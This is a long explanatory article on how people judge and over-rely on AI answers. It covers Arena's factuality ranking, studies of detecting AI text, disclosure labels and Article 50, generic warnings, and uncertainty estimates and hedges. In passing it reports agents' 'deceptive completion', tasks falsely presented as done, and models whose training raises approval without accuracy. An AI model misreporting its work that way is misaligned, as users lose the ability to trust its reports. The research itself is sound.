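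People would prefer Q even though P is right more often. Q is also riskier, because people catch most of P's errors but only a third of Q's (last row). Wen and colleagues reported all three measures, so they could tell that approval had risen without a matching rise in accuracy.

Experts can't check every answer on a public website, so Arena uses AI to check a sample. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates its factuality ranking to 14 July 2026. Software picks out claims in the sampled answers that can be checked on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. When two answers are compared, the one with the higher average probability wins the factual contest. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. By default, votes count for 75% of a model's score and the factual contests for 25%.

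Arena has checked more than two million claims in this way. In ordinary chats, 87% of the claims were true. With about five claims per answer, that is roughly two false claims for every three answers, although the sample covers all kinds of models, not only the best.

Votes and factual accuracy were only weakly positively correlated. As accuracy got more weight, OpenAI's models generally kept their rank or rose, while Anthropic's and Google's kept theirs or fell. Most of the models that voters liked best also fell. Some of that drop is expected, because when two measures are weakly correlated, the models that score highest on one usually score closer to average on the other.

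The combined score can be the same for an appealing model with mediocre accuracy and a dull one that is nearly always right, a difference that matters to a user with a factual question. Arena lets visitors change the weight, so they can look at the two extremes separately. The factual score doesn't count important omissions or claims that a web search can't settle. It also averages over claims, so an answer with two errors in twenty claims scores the same as one with a single error in ten.

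Votes are an even weaker guide to *agents*, models that carry out long tasks such as building a website, because the user sees mainly the finished product. Arena's ranking of agents, which started in June 2026, therefore also uses people's behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent made. A download is a sign that someone relies on the agent's work, but people download faulty files too. In October, Arena added an index of failures that includes "deceptive completion", which a user may not notice before giving the agent a good rating.

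## Does telling people that AI wrote something make them judge it better?

Readers, unlike developers, can't change what a model is rewarded for, so lawmakers and online platforms have turned to *disclosure*, telling readers that AI produced a text or that AI can make mistakes. They hope people will read a text more carefully if they know where it came from. This can work only if readers wouldn't otherwise recognise the text as AI-written, and most wouldn't.

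### Can readers recognise AI text on their own?

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or a language model. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, reports that they were right 50–52% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, they relied on the same mistaken cues, such as thinking that good grammar and mentions of family life indicated a human author.

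In newer studies, readers do slightly better than chance at identifying AI-written text. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by language models. People were right about 59% of the time, and two automatic detectors were right 88% of the time.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked 504 people to judge both who wrote a piece of news and whether it was true. The texts came from human writers and from seven older models, including GPT-4o. Participants recognised AI texts as AI 44.6% of the time when the texts were true and 58.6% of the time when they were false. They may have been treating falsehood as a sign of AI, which would make true AI text the hardest to spot. (The paper also gives an overall rate of 58.4%, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures unless nearly all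 the AI texts were false.)

Some people are much better at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by AI. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones, and still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. On the same articles, the five who used models for writing all the time flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once.

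The heavy users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others were suspicious of any fancy word. However, the researchers had found one excellent judge and then hired four more people like her, so the result shows that some people can spot AI text but gives little evidence of how common the skill is. Even among these five, one missed all 30 AI articles in the hardest batch, where the researchers had disguised the AI text.

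*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) also aimed to find the upper limit of human performance at detecting AI text, and its 19 annotators reached 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. Software can detect AI text too, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the best commercial language models now match purpose-built detectors. But ordinary readers don't normally check articles with a detector before reading them, so for most of them a label is new information.

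### Why less trust is not better judgement

An AI label can make people trust a text less or find it less persuasive, but neither effect means that they have become better at telling true statements from false ones. Someone who believes nothing is hard to mislead, but also rejects every true statement.

Suppose a label lowers a reader's confidence in every answer by the same amount, c. If R is her original confidence in a right answer and W her confidence in a wrong one, the difference between them after the label is

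(R − c) − (W − c) = R − W

The difference and her AUC haven't changed, but her calibration can get better or worse. Suppose a label lowered the confidence of Reader A, from the earlier example, from 90% to 60% on every answer. Her calibration error would fall from 0.30 to zero if the model is right six times out of ten, but rise from zero to 0.30 if it is right nine times out of ten.

Some evidence suggests that people can be more suspicious without being much more accurate. In the news experiment by Loth and colleagues, people who were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more inclined to suspect a machine author (a correlation of 0.20), but hardly any more accurate. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that people already lean slightly towards judging online news as false, and warn that badly designed lessons about generative AI could make them even less likely to believe genuine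 news.

Researchers can only tell whether an AI label improves judgement by putting it on both true and false texts and comparing the effects, but few experiments do this.

### Labels on true and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, did. In their first experiment, which ran in 2023, nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 news headlines, half true and half false. Each headline appeared either in its original wording or as rewritten by ChatGPT (version 3.5). Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, from 1 to 6, and the other half rated how likely they were to share them. These are the main differences in the accuracy ratings:

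| | Difference in accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| True headlines compared with false ones, no labels | +1.32 |
| ChatGPT's wording compared with the original, no labels | +0.23 |
| AI label on AI headlines | −0.21 |
| "False" label on false headlines | −0.58 |

The AI label lowered ratings by a similar amount for true and false headlines, so it made people more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. It lowered ratings about as much when it was wrongly applied to human-written headlines as when it was correctly applied to AI-written ones.

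The table also shows that ChatGPT's rewording made headlines seem more accurate, and that the label made them seem less accurate by almost the same amount. Neither the rewording nor the label had anything to do with whether the story was true.

The "False" label did improve judgement, because the researchers put it only on false headlines. It did not significantly change the ratings of true headlines, so the gap between the ratings of true and false headlines grew from about 1.3 points to about 1.9. But somebody has to check each story before labelling it.

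Contrary to some fears, AI labels did not reduce participants' trust in the news generally or make unlabeled headlines seem more credible.

A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested why the label lowers ratings. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. For these participants, the label had no detectable effect. It lowered ratings only when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they got no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see the label without an explanation assume no human was involved.

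In a Chinese experiment, labelling posts as AI-written made people worse at telling accurate posts from misleading ones. Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate eight posts about health and science, four accurate and four misleading, all written by GPT-4. Some carried a red notice that software had detected AI writing. The notice made accurate posts less credible, by about 0.2 if the published coefficient is in points on the five-point scale, and misleading posts more credible.

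Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, which raises ratings of false claims that sound factual, and as cold, which lowers ratings of good explanations. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their own opinions. The researchers had picked accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a trial and misleading ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If doubt moves ratings towards the middle of the scale, accurate posts will score lower and misleading posts higher, whatever people think of machines. The study covers only two topics and eight posts, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

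### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these labels compulsory. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and companies that provide content-generating systems must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest, must disclose this. The duty on text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes the law more broadly, as requiring anyone who deploys AI-generated or manipulated content to label it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026.

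Two American bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, proposed similar rules, but Congress did not pass them.

The exception for reviewed text makes the headline findings less worrying in Europe than elsewhere. If publishers label only what they have to, readers who take the label to mean that no editor was responsible will usually be right. But publishers may also label reviewed text to be safe, and the same assumption would then count against articles that an editor has carefully checked. The label doesn't show whether the text is true in either case.

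### Medical advice

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same written replies to four medical questions, on giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Participants read that the author was a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all the replies and a doctor had corrected them.

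In the first of two experiments, people found the advice slightly less reliable when they thought it came from AI rather than a human doctor, by 0.28 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who thought the advice came from a doctor would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. People also found the AI advice less empathetic but no harder to understand. The results of the second experiment were similar, and participants were also less willing to follow the AI advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

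The label made people think less of the advice and made them less willing to follow it. Because the advice was medically sound, this moved them towards under-reliance. The experiment included no bad advice, so it could not test whether the label helps people reject it.

Adding a doctor to the label didn't help either, as advice labeled "human + AI" scored as low as advice labeled as AI alone. Describing a journalist's involvement, however, had removed the penalty on headlines. The experiments differ in many ways, but explaining AI's role evidently doesn't always reassure people.

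Participants' actions gave less clear results than their self-reports. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. Of those who thought the advice came from a doctor, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for a doctor and AI together. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Believing that AI wrote a text can lower people's ratings of it, even without a label. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They guessed the author correctly about half the time, but rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it.

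Who wrote a text is only one of the things readers respond to, and it may not be the main one. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults read advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible, but in some comparisons it mattered at least as much whether the advice fitted what they already expected. For example, when a heart attack was unlikely, advice to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux seemed less credible than advice to go to the emergency room. The unexpected advice was accurate, so readers doubted it for a reason unrelated to its accuracy, and neither hiding nor showing the author's name would have fixed that.

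### Does a label make a message less persuasive?

A label that makes a text seem less reliable might also make it less convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to no one. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

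The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. These are the differences between the groups:

| | Difference in support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label compared with no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label compared with human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The comparison with no label is more useful for lawmakers, since human-written text would normally carry no label. Its interval suggests that the AI label reduced the message's effect by at most 1.7 points, or less than a fifth. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

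Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Older people were the exception to the general result, since the AI label reduced their support by about 3 points compared with the human label.

This seems to conflict with the headline experiments, though perhaps only slightly. The AI label on headlines lowered accuracy ratings by only 2 to 4 percentage points, an effect that a study of this size could have missed. Gallegos and colleagues also called the model an "expert", which platforms' labels don't do, and their readers had a full argument to judge, which gave them more to go on than 16 headlines alone.

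The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages before the experiment, and a label isn't failing if people are still persuaded by accurate arguments. A better test of whether labels protect people would use messages like those of Costello and colleagues, whose chatbots made false cases for conspiracy theories.

### The cost of admitting to AI use

So far, someone else has attached the label to the text. Often the person who used the AI has to decide whether to mention it, and their own reputation suffers if they do. Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied this in *The Transparency Dilemma*, across jobs ranging from analysis to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed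 AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Schilke and Reimann have unusually broad evidence for the penalty, from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

People also rate doctors lower when told that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor who was described as using AI for diagnosis, treatment or only administration, or whose description didn't mention AI. Trust in the doctor was 3.88 points when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.66 when it only did administrative work, and about 3.6 when it helped with diagnosis or treatment. Participants also rated the doctor as less competent when AI only did administrative work. Patients have little reason to think that a doctor with automated paperwork knows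 less medicine, so at least part of the drop in ratings must come from a general dislike of AI.

People who keep quiet take a risk, because trust falls further when a third party exposes their use of AI than when they admit it, as Schilke and Reimann found. Suppose disclosure costs D in trust and exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is q. Someone who cares only about being trusted will stay silent if

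q × E < D

If being exposed harms a writer twice as much as disclosing AI use, the writer is better off on average staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. Most readers can't recognise AI text, so that chance is often low, and a voluntary disclosure rule rewards people for hiding their use of AI. Readers can therefore infer less from a missing label.

*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found the same trade-off for public health messages in an experiment with 1,500 people. Disclosing at the start that AI had written a message preserved the credibility of the institution behind it, but revealing it afterwards badly damaged trust in the source. Readers who were never told didn't suspect AI.

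But disclosure at the start also made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of its information. This doesn't fit the theory that labels encourage careful reading, since people who read more carefully should have remembered more. Some may have decided that the message wasn't worth their attention.

### "AI can make mistakes"

Chatbot users already know they are reading AI text, so labeling it as AI-written adds no information. Companies use a general warning instead. In January 2026, the warning under ChatGPT's answers read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information."

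Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, tested a more pointed disclosure on 508 German adults in October 2023. Participants read a chat in which a bot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before the chat, half read that the bot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality.

The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the bot (p = 0.114) or how credible they found its answers (p = 0.152). The difference in trustworthiness was about a seventh of a standard deviation. People rated the bot as slightly less objective after the warning, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing opinions of chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the warning did.

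Inattention to the warning cannot fully explain these results. More than half of the participants (55%) failed a question that checked whether they remembered what they had been told about the bot's data, but the results were much the same when the researchers left these people out. Some participants may have felt they already knew what they were being warned about.

In a second experiment, 1,059 people read the same information about sunscreen, either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, they rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They rated the information's credibility at 5.38 when it came from the scientist and 4.96 when it came from the chatbot. So people care whether a machine or a person is answering, but reminding them that the machine is fallible doesn't change their opinion of it much.

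As with the medical advice, all of ChatAI's answers were correct, so a warning that lowered people's trust would have made them judge these answers less accurately. The study by Greussing and colleagues therefore shows that a general warning has little effect, but not whether it would help anyone catch an error.

### When a label can help

The algebra above applies when every text carries the same label, as a chatbot's answers do. In a news feed that mixes human and AI articles, labels can help readers judge accuracy if the two kinds of article differ in how often they are wrong. Suppose 95 of 100 human articles are accurate, and 70 of 100 AI articles are. A reader who saw only the labels, and trusted the human articles more, would distinguish accurate articles from inaccurate ones with an AUC of 0.72. That is higher than people achieved when they read GPT-3.5's answers and judged them for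 themselves.

This depends on the AI articles being less accurate. If 95 of them were accurate too, the label would not help readers tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones, and the AUC would be 0.5. If the AI articles were more accurate, a reader who distrusted the label would do worse than chance. A habit of marking down AI text could therefore become harmful as models become more accurate, even if it was once sensible.

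A label can also help readers by prompting them to check sources. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers saw news with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Both kinds of disclosure made them check the sources more often, especially the detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure reduced trust, and it also reduced subscriptions, though about two thirds of participants said they preferred it. In interviews, participants said they checked sources mainly because the topic interested them, which suggests that labels will prompt the least checking on articles people skim.

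Checking answers can make people's beliefs more accurate even if the label doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a user checks 10 of every 100 answers at random. On average, she will find one of the ten errors. If a warning makes her check 30 answers, she will find three, but she has to do 20 extra checks to find the two additional errors. With a model that is right 99% of the time, those 20 checks would find an error only about one time in five. She would do better if the warning appeared only on answers for which the model had low confidence.

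## Does telling people how uncertain the model is reduce over-reliance?

To warn people only about doubtful answers, developers need a way to identify those answers. They can estimate a model's uncertainty in several ways, and the better estimates are clearly more accurate than guessing. But a warning based on these estimates will still miss many errors and appear on many correct answers. It is also far from certain that people will react to the warning as its designers hope.

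### How to estimate a model's uncertainty

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used them to score every word of an answer. A model may write "uncertainty" as three tokens, "un", "certain" and "ty". The researchers averaged the logarithms of the three probabilities and calculated

uncertainty of the word = 1 − e^(average log probability)

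If the tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word's uncertainty would be 0.29.

These probabilities measure how likely the model is to use particular words, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. A model that could equally well write "doctor" or "physician" gives each a middling probability, even if it is sure of the fact. The probability can also be too high when a model reasons before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the reasoning has named C as the answer, the token "C" becomes very likely whether or not C is right.

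Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found an extreme case of overconfidence when GPT-4.1 picked puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of its picks were right. Rescaling the probabilities lowered their average to 53%, which fixed the overconfidence but did not make it any easier to tell the right picks from the wrong ones. Token probabilities were not available for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

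Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "true", as Steyvers and colleagues did for trivia. One can also ask for a percentage, which works with any model. When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how likely each puzzle piece was to be the one the person meant, it gave its own pick 55% on average, close to its real accuracy. These stated percentages were much better calibrated than the raw token probabilities but practically no better at identifying errors, with an AUC of 0.648 compared with 0.644.

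*Semantic entropy* takes more work:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, however the model worded them.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is

entropy = −(sum over all groups of share × ln(share))

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a minor painter was born. It names Lyon six times, Lille three times and Nice once. "Lyon, France" and "She was born in Lyon" count as the same answer because they mean the same thing. The entropy across the three answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers named Lyon, and 2.30 if they named ten different cities.

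This avoids the problem with synonyms, but it multiplies the computation needed for every question. It also measures only how consistent the model is. If the painter was born in Lille and the model answers Lyon ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong.

### How accurate are the estimates?

In *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some questions required exact arithmetic or picturing moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for a detail that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

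The researchers used the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence will score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 each, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest models tested.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration are different abilities, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That is weak support, since its score equals the best one to three decimal places. A better example is the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%, but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. Anyone who stated their overall accuracy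 for every answer would score 0.208 at the volunteer's accuracy and 0.143 at Gemini's. So the volunteer gained far more than Gemini did from knowing which answers were shaky. A single volunteer can't represent people in general, of course, and a quarter of the questions were ones that a person would easily recognise as unknowable.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. One of the sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty of a question while keeping everything else the same. A model learns a person's sex and that the person has reached a certain age. It guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability:

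probability = sum over all ages in the range of (chance of living to that age) × (chance of dying at that age)

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and their accuracy was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5%, and their accuracy was 92.0%. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the *hard-easy effect*. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and changes less than accuracy does. A model's stated confidence is therefore most inflated on hard questions, where users would benefit most from a warning.

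Models that reason at length did much better on LifeEval. Their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models, and their average confidence was almost exactly right. But difficulty is easy to judge on LifeEval, where a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. A question about an obscure person's birthday contains no such clue, so the reasoning models may do less well on ordinary facts.

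Part of the overconfidence comes from how chat software marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026) tested six models with public weights. The models gave up to 26% higher confidence to an answer marked as their own than to the identical answer marked as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it improved calibration, also by up to 26%, without retraining. This change will do little for discrimination if the excess confidence is about the same for every answer.

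### What a weak signal costs

For someone deciding which answers to check, discrimination (how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones) matters more than calibration. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. In a 2024 study by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4's AUC was at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

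Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71. To lower its error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it was least sure of, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 out of every 75. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of them. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches 0.95, which no published method comes close to on questions of this kind. Most of the leading models in the review rarely decline a question, which suggests that developers are unwilling to lose so many right answers.

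Yona and colleagues suspect that the limit is fundamental and that models lack the information needed to separate all their errors from their knowledge. They point out that models make some errors with high internal confidence, and training models to report their own misbehaviour has not taught them to report factual mistakes. This shows that current methods fall short, but it is hard to infer from it that the limit is permanent. Several of the AUCs also come from models that were already old in 2026.

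They propose keeping the doubtful answers and hedging them. "I'm not sure" would mean that the model might well give a different answer if the user asked again. They define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a suitably hedged mistake no longer counts as one. The answer is still wrong, though, and the hedge reduces the harm only if readers take it into account.

### Do readers take notice of "I'm not sure"?

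Wording alone can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Some results in between would be hard for a developer to predict, such as 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" but only 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

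Hedges had a much smaller effect when people had a full answer to read. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, choosing four right ones and four wrong ones. One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong.

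| | Answers that matched the AI's | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI, "It's not clear" | 78% | 68% |
| AI, "I'm not sure" | 75% | 73% |

The "I'm not sure" group agreed with the AI significantly less than the group that saw no hedges, and got significantly more questions right. The "It's not clear" group differed in the same direction, but those differences could be due to chance. People without AI did best, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong and people without AI used their own web searches for 93% of their answers.

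Lower agreement helps only if people mostly stop agreeing with wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong AI answers separately. This table shows how often participants accepted each kind:

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
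| "It's not clear" group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| "It's not clear" group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

Both phrases reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, even though the hedges were random and gave no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges probably prompted people to check. In the "I'm not sure" group, participants said they had done their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. People who look up an answer will often confirm it if it is right and drop it if it is wrong.

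A few hedges seem to have made people more careful with every answer, which may explain much of the benefit. The "I'm not sure" group got 76% of the questions with hedged answers right and 74% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group that saw no hedges got 64% right. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25).

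This may explain why later papers describe the result differently. Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, which is true when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within a group. But accuracy did improve in the main test, which compared groups.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A long answer may be reliable in some places and doubtful in others, so it seems sensible to show readers where the doubt lies. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this on 192 Americans, nearly all with university degrees. The task was much like the one Kim and colleagues had used, with eight hard medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of these displays:

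- **Whole answer:** a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about its answer.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each.
- **Words:** red shading on the words to which the model had given low probabilities.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 66% |
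| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The most detailed display, the shaded words, had the opposite of its intended effect. People who saw it agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

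The researchers suggest that shading a few words red may have reassured people about the rest of the answer. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a form of checking in itself. People who saw the diagram were also less confident in their final answers, so they can't have found it entirely reassuring.

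The displays differed in more than detail, so it is too early to conclude that fine detail is harmful. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages the model stated. The researchers also chose not to correct the model's overconfident estimates, because they wanted to reflect what current systems would show. More accurate estimates or easier questions might have led to better decisions. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident in the results, but got half of the questions right.

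Showing people a single confidence score can also make them more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 participants answered questions before and after seeing a model's answers. Among those who saw only the answers, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.0% and confidence from 66.7% to 77.7%. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose slightly more, from 62.4% to 69.9%, but confidence rose from 68.5% to 84.5%. The stated confidence did little to help them identify which answers to doubt, and their overconfidence grew from 6 points to about 15, compared with 4 to 9 in the other group.

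### Hedges in the right place

The random hedges in the medical experiment could help only by prompting people to check, but a hedge that appears mainly on wrong answers could also show people which answers are likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues compared these two kinds of hedge using recordings of people and GPT-4.1 solving a puzzle together. Only the person could see the target pattern, and only the AI could see the pieces. The person might ask for "the pink piece" when there were several, and the AI would place one and report what it had done.

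210 people in Britain read these exchanges and said whether they would accept each of the AI's moves. Only 36% of the moves were right. Some participants read the AI's original messages, which were often vague. Others read messages that described the chosen piece precisely, with or without hedges.

| | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
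| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Description, with hedges on actual errors | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |

The last column shows how well people told right moves from wrong ones. With the original messages, they could not tell them apart. A precise description helped even without mentioning uncertainty, because people could compare it with what had been asked for. Hedging on actual errors helped further and barely changed how people judged the right moves. Participants who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as another group who could see the AI's board.

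No real system could place hedges this way, because it would need to know which moves were wrong. When the researchers used the model's own uncertainty instead, 29 of the 42 hedged moves were wrong (69%). This was hardly better than hedging at random, since 64% of all the moves were wrong. Participants still believed the hedges, and their acceptance of correct moves that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%.

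Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. These moves may have gained some credibility, but the change is small and could be due to chance. Any selective warning still risks making unmarked errors more credible, because readers can take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Part of the trouble was that the model's uncertainty rose with some kinds of difficulty but not others. Vague instructions raised it a lot. Adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the uncertainty, because the model often chose a look-alike with nearly the same confidence. The same problem might arise when a shopper asks about one of two products with similar names.

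Participants in this study read about puzzle moves without facing their consequences, so the exact numbers won't carry over to questions about health or law. The results are compatible with the better ones that Steyvers and colleagues got by matching the wording to the model's confidence, because that confidence was a fairly good guide to errors. On the puzzle moves shown to participants, GPT-4.1's stated belief had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, so it gave them no useful information.

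In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared cars using a search tool that highlighted figures the model was uncertain about. The researchers designed the tasks so that the figures were mostly correct and high-confidence in the first two comparisons, but often wrong and highlighted in the third. Kim and colleagues count this among the early studies that support showing uncertainty, and note that the support is strongest when the estimates are well calibrated.

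### What people think "confidence" means

Even a good confidence estimate can be misread. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about indicators such as "high confidence" and "85%". All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the indicators meant. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

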